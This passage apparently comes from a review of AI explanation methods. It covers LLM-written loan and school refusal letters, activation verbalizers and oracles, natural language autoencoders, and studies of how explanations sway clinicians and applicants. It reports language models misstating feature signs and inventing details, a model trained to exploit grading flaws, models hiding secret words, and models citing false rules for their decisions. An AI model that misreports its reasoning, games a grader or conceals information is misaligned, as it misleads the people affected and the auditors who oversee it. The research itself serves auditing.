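The language model also replaced some employees' details with the most common value among accepted employees, then adapted the explanation to fit. People who had received job offers from other companies read that they had received few, and that this could indicate low confidence in their present job. This happened in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included protected attributes and in 20 of 38 when it omitted them. An employee would probably notice a false statement about her own job offers, but she could not know that a letter had reversed the sign of a feature score.

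For a third of the students, all three top inputs pointed towards passing. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B wrongly described some of these inputs as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

The task probably encouraged this. SHAP scores explain why an estimate differs from an average, and the cut-off for remedial classes was only a 10 per cent risk of failing. Suppose a student's estimated risk is 15 per cent and the average is 30 per cent. Her most important inputs may all have lowered her estimated risk, but she is still over the cut-off. An accurate letter would include the fact that the cut-off is low, but the language model was prompted to explain the decision mainly through the top three inputs.

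### Who gets the worse letters

These errors affected some groups more than others. Among the Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini gave the correct sign for the most important input for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men, largely because 53 per cent of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26 per cent of the men. It gave the correct sign for 34 per cent of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67 per cent of older ones. When the prompt described the younger employees as older, their figure was almost the same, at 32 per cent, so the errors were caused by their other details and not by the age in the prompt.

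Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant differences in faithfulness, most of them between groups, and none involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. But these stronger models still treated groups differently in other ways. When the prompt disclosed race and gender, 38 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters to non-white law applicants included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12 per cent of its letters to white applicants. The figure for the non-white applicants fell to 10 per cent when the prompt described them as white.

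The disclaimers were true, but they took up space in a 250-word letter. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 per cent of the inputs outside the top three, compared with 28.0 per cent when the prompt withheld protected attributes. GPT-4.1's letters to students were slightly less positive for boys than for girls, and describing girls as boys made their letters less positive.

GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28 per cent of its letters to students in poor health and 2 per cent of those to students in good health. In nearly half of the mentions to students in poor health, it claimed that health had affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the primary model had not used health.

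Withholding protected attributes removed most of the differences in tone and content, but not the false statements that arose from people's other details. The only set-up without significant group differences used one of the two stronger models and withheld the attributes. With 100 people per data set, the study could have missed smaller differences. Lenders also face a dilemma about privacy, because a small model that a bank can run on its own computers keeps applicants' details in-house but may write less faithful letters. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation, does not mention differences in explanations between groups.

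### Checking and rewriting

He and Martens used the automatic checks to correct narratives. A language model extracts the values, signs and ranks from a narrative, an ordinary program compares them with the SHAP table, and another language model call rewrites the text using the list of errors. The check initially flagged 30 of 100 narratives as unfaithful. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number flagged fell to 6 after one rewrite and 3 after the second.

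Some of the original errors came from common sense, as when a narrative described a lack of family support as a disadvantage although it had raised the student's predicted chance of passing. The feedback corrected most errors of this kind. Many of the remaining problems were checking mistakes, because words such as "slightly" and "minor" make it hard to tell which input a narrative treats as more important. When five language models voted on what a narrative claimed, only one narrative was still flagged, although in some other set-ups all five misread the same text.

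He and Martens also added a language model that suggested ways to make the text flow better. Its suggestions undid most of the improvement, leaving 25 or 28 unfaithful narratives, depending on the design. For example, it suggested grouping the favourable factors together, which broke their order of importance.

A fixed template could copy values, signs and ranks from the table without error, so a bank doesn't need a language model for that. The language model adds the reasons that connect them. The system by He and Martens extracts the general assumption behind each reason but does not score it.

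### Explaining an untrained model

A language model might also ignore the scores and write from general knowledge. *DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a primary model that predicts how well substances dissolve. Given the same prompts, a language model explained both the trained primary model and a copy with random settings. If it were using only general chemistry knowledge, the two sets of explanations should be similar. Another language model compared 30 pairs and rated their agreement at 1.83 out of 5 on average, which suggests that the explanations depended on the evidence from the primary model.

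Ramani and colleagues conclude that the explanations are "strictly faithful", but the test cannot show this. A language model that reversed every sign would also pass, because it would still write different explanations for the two models. Some disagreement was inevitable because the language model also sees the prediction, and the two models will usually predict different values. To interpret the 1.83, readers would also need to know how closely two explanations of the same trained model agree.

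Twenty-two chemists also rated the explanations of 15 predictions, giving them an average of 3.75 out of 5 for quality. When the chemists tried to predict solubility themselves, they chose the right range 17.9 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Their ratings are therefore better evidence that the chemistry sounded right than that the explanations matched the model.

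In this design, the language model interprets the scores before it is given the prediction, so it cannot fit its interpretation to the prediction. The same order might help a bank write letters of refusal. The bank could ask the language model to explain an applicant's scores before telling it that the application had failed. None of these studies tested this on refusals.

### Doing the calculations first

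Kim and colleagues tried to prevent errors by giving the language model less to work out. Their primary model predicts stock returns from 30 inputs, and the language model describes how the importance of those inputs changed over six months. When the language model, Qwen3-32B, received only the monthly figures, 70 per cent of its factual claims matched the evidence. The share rose to 90 per cent when a program calculated the trends in advance, and to 99.6 per cent when the program also identified which inputs had overtaken others.

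These percentages cover a structured list of claims that the language model produced alongside its prose, not the prose itself. Kim and colleagues therefore had a second language model read the text of 400 narratives. The second model identified the correct trend in 399 of them, but rated them only about 2 out of 5 for combining the evidence into a coherent interpretation. Keeping the first model close to the evidence may have removed some of the connected reasoning meant to distinguish the narratives from a table.

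Kim and colleagues also deliberately added context by giving the language model examples of past periods in which the importance of the inputs had changed in similar ways, along with what the market did next. Ten non-expert readers with an interest in investing rated the narratives with these examples higher on all five questions, and the average rose from 3.16 to 3.62 out of 5. The biggest increase was in their willingness to use such narratives.

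The examples had little demonstrated predictive value. When Kim and colleagues used them to estimate the next month's market return, the average error was 4.00 percentage points, compared with 4.04 for randomly chosen past periods. They offered the examples as background, not as forecasts, but readers still rated the narratives that included them as more useful for making decisions.

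## Language models that describe another model's internal state

The language models that wrote refusal letters were given a table of feature scores, but not the primary model's internal numbers. If the primary model is also a language model, researchers can give those numbers to the explainer. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, and every layer of the network updates the list. These numbers are called the model's *activations*, and a language model that describes them in words is called a *verbalizer*.

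Activations are part of a model's computation, so they should be better evidence than the inputs and outputs that LIME and SHAP use. But the language model describing the activations may still answer from its own general knowledge instead.

### How a verbalizer receives activations

OpenAI researchers tried an early version of the idea in 2023. They showed GPT-4 passages of text, along with measurements of how strongly one neuron (a single unit) of the older model GPT-2 responded to each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to, then used the description to predict the neuron's responses. The researchers compared these predictions with the actual responses.

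Newer verbalizers take another model's activations into their own layers and process them like their own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods of this kind. In one of them, Patchscopes, a researcher runs the primary model on a text, copies the activation for one token, and inserts it into a verbalizer that is processing an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is". The verbalizer then completes the sentence. A verbalizer that is a copy of the primary model needs no extra training, because both models represent information in the same way.

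In LatentQA-style training, researchers further train, or fine-tune, the verbalizer to answer questions about another model's activations. They need questions whose answers they already know, so they might secretly instruct a chatbot to talk like a pirate, collect its activations during a conversation, and train the verbalizer to answer "What is the assistant's tone?"

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this training to produce verbalizers that could answer any question about activations. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive, and had the oracle predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The oracle's prompt has a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the primary model's activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at that placeholder:

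$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. If $v_i$ is ten times as long as $h_i$, the formula shrinks it to a tenth of its length before adding it. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the primary model's activation but not its length.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

Researchers had often tested verbalizers on simple facts. For example, the primary model processes a text that names the United States, and the verbalizer has to give the country's currency from that model's activations. Li and colleagues compared verbalizers with a baseline in which the same language model read the text and the question but received no activations.

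On Llama 3, the trained verbalizer and the baseline both averaged 0.64 across six kinds of fact, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, the baseline scored 0.68 and the trained verbalizer 0.61. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence that a verbalizer reports knowledge encoded in the primary model. For example, the verbalizer could recover the words "United States" from the activations and supply "dollar" itself.

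Li and colleagues checked whether that was possible by training another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 then answered the questions using only the reconstructed text and also averaged 0.64.

PersonaQA, a collection of biographies of invented people, was created to separate the primary model's knowledge from the verbalizers'. The biographies include attributes such as a country and a favourite food. The primary model was fine-tuned on them, but the verbalizers were not. In the strictest version, where even the attributes were fictional, both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes, although the primary model had learned them.

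Another version used realistic attributes that fitted the people's names, and the trained verbalizer gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes and trained the primary model on the shuffled biographies, the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3 per cent. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the primary model had learned, so they were probably based on the names.

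They also fine-tuned the verbalizer on fictional people, then gave it activations from a model that had never learned about them. A verbalizer that reported only the primary model's knowledge should have scored zero. The table gives the trained verbalizer's accuracy, averaged over the six attributes:

| Which model had learned the fictional people | Verbalizer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the primary model | 0.00 |
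| Both models | 0.24 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.27 |

The first row comes from a smaller set of people. In the other two rows, each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Even so, the verbalizer did no better when the primary model had learned the facts than when it had not. A reader could not have told that the facts came from the verbalizer, just as a patient could not tell if an explainer had added intensive care to a model's reasons. Li and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

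### Secrets that are not in the text

Activation oracles have nevertheless recovered information that they could not have got from the text or their own training. Karvonen and colleagues used twenty copies of a model, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. They collected activations while each copy responded to prompts that did not mention the word, then asked the oracle to name it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, but it named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best competing method that used the model's internal state.

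The oracle beat the other interpretability methods on two more tests. On one of the three tests, however, it did worse than a method that did not use the model's internal state. In that method, researchers gave the model an opening such as "The secret is" and let it finish.

These results are compatible with the PersonaQA experiments. The secret was an ordinary word that the oracle could already express, and each copy had mainly learned to hint at it. A fictional person's favourite food is one fact among hundreds and may leave a much weaker trace. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) also reports that oracles give few correct answers on PersonaQA.

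Oracles can still do well on many other questions by reconstructing the nearby text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to discourage this during training. They gave the oracle activations from the first part of a model's written reasoning and asked about the second part, choosing questions that would be hard to answer by reading the first. With this and other changes, the score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. Their oracles still frequently invented details.

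### When to believe an oracle

An oracle's wrong answers are as fluent as its correct ones. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on the secret-word task, and between 17 and 65 per cent of the answers were correct. Asking an oracle for a numerical confidence score was useless. In two examples from one oracle, a correct answer and a wrong one both came with a score of 100 per cent.

Repeating the question worked better. When Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers each time, the right answer in that pair came up in 75 per cent of its samples and the wrong one in 10 per cent. Giving the oracle a list of 20 possible words to choose from also improved accuracy, in one case more than doubling it. But an auditor looking for an unknown secret may not have such a list.

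Bauer and colleagues filtered an oracle's answers by whether they agreed with each other. Without the filter, 46.6 per cent of answers were correct. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 per cent were correct, but only 19.4 per cent of cases remained. The filter therefore discarded roughly three-fifths of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones.

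Agreement cannot help if the oracle has learned not to report something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles trained on a suspicious model's own activations did worse than oracles trained on other models, although an auditor might expect them to do best. In their clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35 per cent for oracles trained on models with the same secret.

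A simple classifier could still detect the word in these oracles' activations, so the information had reached them but did not appear in their answers. The oracles may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training and never helped answer the training questions. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all requests for the secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

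### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

All this training depends on questions with known answers, which are hard to write if nobody knows what an activation represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the problem. An autoencoder is a system that compresses something and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. In the Anthropic team's design, the compressed version is a short English text:

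1. A verbalizer receives an activation $h$ from the primary model and writes a description $z$.
2. A second language model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own estimate of the activation, $R(z)$.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller.

The error and the usual measure of success are:

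$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,\qquad \text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This objective does not require the description to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by asking another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read snippets of text and guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. Both halves of the autoencoder train on these guesses, which brings the variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4. The main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

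The descriptions have led to some discoveries that other evidence supports. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in its original language.

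The researchers also tested whether the contents of a description affect what the model does. In one experiment, Claude received a request for an odd number along with a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description, converted both versions to activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, it probably changed how Claude represented the reward.

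Another experiment used a model that Anthropic had trained on fake documents about flaws in automated grading, and then trained to exploit those flaws. AI agents with an autoencoder could find the cause of the model's odd behaviour without access to its training data. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned from the fake documents, and some of what it wrote may have come from its own memory, as in PersonaQA. That matters less to an auditor here, because the memory came from the model being audited.

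### False descriptions with good scores

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain *confabulations*, or invented details. The verbalizer's description of a passage about Korean history, for example, included a historical source that the passage never mentioned. In their Opus 4.6 autoencoder, the text supported 64 per cent of claims about its general theme but only 24 per cent of claims about specific details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims.

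These tests cover only claims about the text, which researchers can check against the text itself. Verbalizers are built to make claims about the model's internal state, such as that it was "thinking about" a reward, and researchers cannot look up whether those claims are true.

Good reconstruction does not settle the matter either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that it shows only that a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, not that the description correctly states what the activation does. An experiment from summer 2026, which Denamganaï (2026) cites in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes the difference plain. The experimenters trained autoencoders on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. For one of them, they told Claude to write false statements about each snippet instead of its best guesses.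 The results at the end of training were:

| Starting descriptions | Variance explained | Plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the main training. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have provided much of the information required for reconstruction. The reconstructor may also have learned to decode falsehoods that varied regularly with the text. Training did remove some useless material, since a sentence about destroying Carthage that the experimenters added to every starting description disappeared within 100 steps. The experimenters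 used a small model and less data than Anthropic, whose autoencoders make far more plausible claims.

Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers will draw correct conclusions from the descriptions. If a verbalizer swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but readers would mistake rewards for penalties and vice versa.

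Denamganaï then tested what other language models could learn from reading the descriptions. These readers could usually tell which conversation a description came from, but found it much harder to tell a true account of the conversation from similar accounts with one or two false details. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled evidence and 100 is perfect, a reader with the descriptions scored 12 for one primary model and about 25 for another, while a reader with the conversation itself scored 92 to 100.

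An auditor who has the conversation doesn't need a verbalizer for that task, so Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which could not be determined from the conversation. A simple classifier could find this information in the activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Useful and mostly false

Descriptions can be informative even when most of their claims are unsupported or false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. Yet a language model that read only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96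 per cent of the time.

One example suggests how this can happen. The source text gave a performer's stage name and his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave several wrong names, including Kristopher Ellis, but a reader could still learn from it that the text was about somebody's real name.

When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. Lek and colleagues also showed that the training signal can fail to reward a more informative description. Suppose a description narrows the possible activations from four directions (up, down, left and right) to two (left and right). The average is zero in both cases, so a reconstructor that must make one best guess does no better, and the verbalizer gets no extra reward.

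Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between left and up, a description that rules out up now helps the reconstructor. On three models, this limited the growth in confabulation while keeping much of the gain in usefulness. Flow-NLA still rewards descriptions for helping to predict activations rather than for being true.

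### Whether a model explains itself better

Norvig's proposal was to train a separate system to produce the explanation, but a language model can also explain its own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help anyone predict what the model will do next. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another language model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. If $a$ is the share of correct predictions, the gain is:

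$$\text{gain}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it cuts errors from 30 to 21 in every hundred predictions, a reduction of 30 per cent. Across 18 models, the reduction ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

Any sensible explanation might help this much, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore borrowed an idea from Binder and colleagues' work on introspection in language models. If a model has special access to its own workings, its explanations should be more useful than those of an outsider that sees only its inputs and outputs. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The GPT-5 family had the largest advantage, with a gain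 of 35.9 per cent from the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent from other models'.

This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but outsiders' explanations gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. The outsiders also had no access to activations, so the experiment does not show whether a model explains itself better than a verbalizer would.

For 5 to 15 per cent of predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the men and women changed places.

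The models in these tests had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make decisions by hidden rules, with up to four questions in each rule. Some models learned to explain their rule honestly, some learned no explanations, and others learned to cite a false rule that used entirely different inputs. A language model acting as an auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict others. Its accuracy, in per cent, depended on what else it received:

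| Additional evidence | Honest models | Models without explanations | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |

Relevance patching is a feature attribution method that scores each input using the model's internal computation. It was less helpful than an honest explanation, but it worked about equally well on all three kinds of model. Most of the other tools for examining the models' internals made little difference. Zhong and colleagues found that those tools mainly detected which inputs were present, not which ones affected the decision. They did not test verbalizers.

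An auditor of a real model does not know which column of the table applies. She can get some evidence by using the model's explanation to predict decisions she has not yet seen, then checking those predictions. The false rules in *Pando* would often fail this check if she tried enough cases where the true and false rules disagree.

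## What explanations do to the judgement of their readers

An auditor can test an explanation by using it to predict decisions she hasn't yet seen. A doctor or loan officer rarely has time for that. She gets one recommendation and one explanation, and must decide whether to follow the advice. An explanation improves her judgement if it makes her more likely to accept good advice and less likely to accept bad advice. Most experiments on this question were done before language models were commonly used to generate explanations, so they tested heat maps, highlighted words and feature scores.

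### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They had no AI help with the first two cases. For the next six they also saw a model's estimates, which came from a standard model in three cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three. About half the clinicians were also shown heat maps of the parts of each X-ray that had most influenced the model.

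One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, and not the lungs. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. It changed as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
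|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased model's help, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake each. The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians mainly erred by diagnosing illnesses that patients did not have.

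The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made the loss slightly worse or recovered more than half of it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. The flaws of a real model would usually be harder to see, though clinicians might look more carefully when a real patient is at risk than they did in this online survey.

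### Accepting right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

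On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88 per cent. In none of the three tasks were people significantly more accurate with explanations than with confidence scores alone, even when a researcher had chosen the highlights by hand.

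The averages conceal two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. If $p$ is the share of advice that is right, $a$ is the gain in accuracy on those cases, and $b$ is the loss on the others, the overall change is:

$$\Delta=p\,a-(1-p)\,b$$

Suppose an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. If 84 per cent of the advice is right, their accuracy on a yes-or-no task rises by 0.84 × 5 − 0.16 × 5 = 3.4 points, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. For the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice to cancel out, as they roughly did on the beer reviews, the loss on each piece of wrong advice must be about five times the gain on each piece of right advice.

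Some earlier studies may have found that explanations helped only because they made people agree more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were. In every previous study that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI did better alone than with a human partner. In one on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87.0 per cent, and the two together 74.6 per cent, so any explanation that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their joint accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a similar problem, because the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. They acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired performance.

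Specialists may gain little from explanations even when the AI's advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

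The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misclassified one, people who saw its highlights were about 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could classify those reviews correctly by themselves, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

### Why people go along with an explanation

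One proposed mechanism is that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people who heard an explanation became more inclined to agree, even if the explanation was wrong.

Technical training does not remove this tendency. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which eleven AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular explanation tools to examine an income-prediction model. The tools sometimes helped them find missing data, but the professionals also misread the charts and became too willing to deploy the model, even when the researchers had altered the output to make no sense. A survey of about 200 practitioners found similar confusion. Harmanpreet Kaur, one of the researchers, was surprised that people made up stories to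 account for oddities in the data. They were adding their own context, much as Claude did when it wrote about a borrower's financial cushion.

Reading the model itself does not always prevent this. The same article mentions a 2018 study by Microsoft researcher Jennifer Wortman Vaughan in which non-experts sometimes found it harder to detect and correct a transparent model's mistakes. Too much information can overload people, a practical difficulty for Rudin's proposal to replace opaque models with readable ones.

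Explanations can also affect readers' judgement by making an AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) asked people to solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw a highlighted path through the maze. On hard mazes, people who saw the path were less likely to accept wrong answers, and in an exploratory analysis they were also more accurate. Checking a highlighted path takes much less effort than solving a hard maze from scratch, but it saves little work on an easy one.

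Time pressure should have the opposite effect, because it makes checking harder. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research by Snyder and colleagues that found people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly.

Unlike most post-hoc explanations, the path through a maze also lets people check the answer directly. If the path leads to the exit, the answer is right no matter how the AI found it, so the path is closer to a justification than to an explanation of the model. A heat map over a patient's collarbones, or a letter about low collateral, doesn't prove that the answer is right. The reader must work out what it implies about the model and then whether that makes the answer wrong.

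People may also need explanations of individual decisions less than they need to know when a model fails. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told participants about groups of cases in which an AI made systematic mistakes. This improved the joint accuracy of participants and AI, mainly because participants trusted the AI more on all other cases. Presumably its errors now seemed confined to a few predictable places. The researchers had intended participants to correct the AI within those groups, but participants did so inconsistently.

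### Feeling informed

An applicant who receives a refusal wants to know what happened and what to do next, not whether to follow advice. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, tested this by asking 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. The scenario was based on a real case from the German Credit data.

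Each group of 100 received something different: no explanation, SHAP scores, two counterfactuals, or the full points system of a readable model that refused the same loan. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 and then answered test questions, two on each topic. The average scores were:

| | No explanation | Points system | SHAP | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand the algorithm" (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
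| Correct on which details counted for or against them (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| "I know how to change my application" (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Correct on how to change it (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| "I can predict other decisions" (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Correct on other decisions (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

SHAP did best on the question it is designed to answer, which is whether a detail counted for or against the applicant. People who read SHAP scores also felt significantly better able to change their application, but they were hardly better at it than people with no explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem gives reason to expect this mistake.

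Contrary to common sense, applicants would have improved their chances by asking for a larger loan, of €3,500. The counterfactuals helped readers see this, but made them significantly worse at predicting how the algorithm would respond to other details, such as more approved loans in the past. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention away from everything they did not mention. The points system improved all six scores, which supports Rudin's case, although a system with only six inputs is unusually easy to read.

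The gap between the ratings and the test scores is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on questionnaires. The medical imaging review describes a questionnaire study of 118 participants in which counterfactual images scored higher than LIME and another method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, and their answers do not show whether they would have made better diagnoses. The same caution applies to readers' preference for explanatory narratives.

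### An explanation that leaves out race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built a model that people ought to reject. It predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or reoffend, using rules that mentioned race and gender. The researchers had already asked 47 law students which inputs such a model should and should not use, and every student objected to race and gender. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, so the researchers left both out of the model.

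They then fitted three surrogate models to it. All three reproduced at least 97 per cent of its decisions, but they used different inputs. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the inputs they wanted | 10% |
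| Surrogate with neither | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the inputs they wanted | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the difference between 9.1 and 88 per cent is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The experiment also shows that a surrogate with high fidelity can still mislead readers, because it can use inputs correlated with race to hide the model's use of race. Rudin worried about the opposite error, in which an explanation wrongly indicates that a model uses race.

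Six other students could explore the model with an interactive tool, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The group was very small, but the result supports Norvig's preference for a conversation over a single statement.

The type of explanation can also determine whether people notice discrimination. In a companion to the French credit study, *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021), the algorithm sometimes refused applicants because they were women. Only people who received SHAP explanations reacted significantly more negatively to the sexist decisions than to the ordinary ones. Counterfactual explanations provoked the least objection, probably because a list of things an applicant could change would not include her sex.

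### Flaws that nobody suspects

The students who used the interactive tool could ask about race because they already knew it might matter. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when people have no such suspicion in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models to rely on an irrelevant feature, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They counted a model as flawed if adding that feature to other images caused it to misclassify more than 85 per cent of them.

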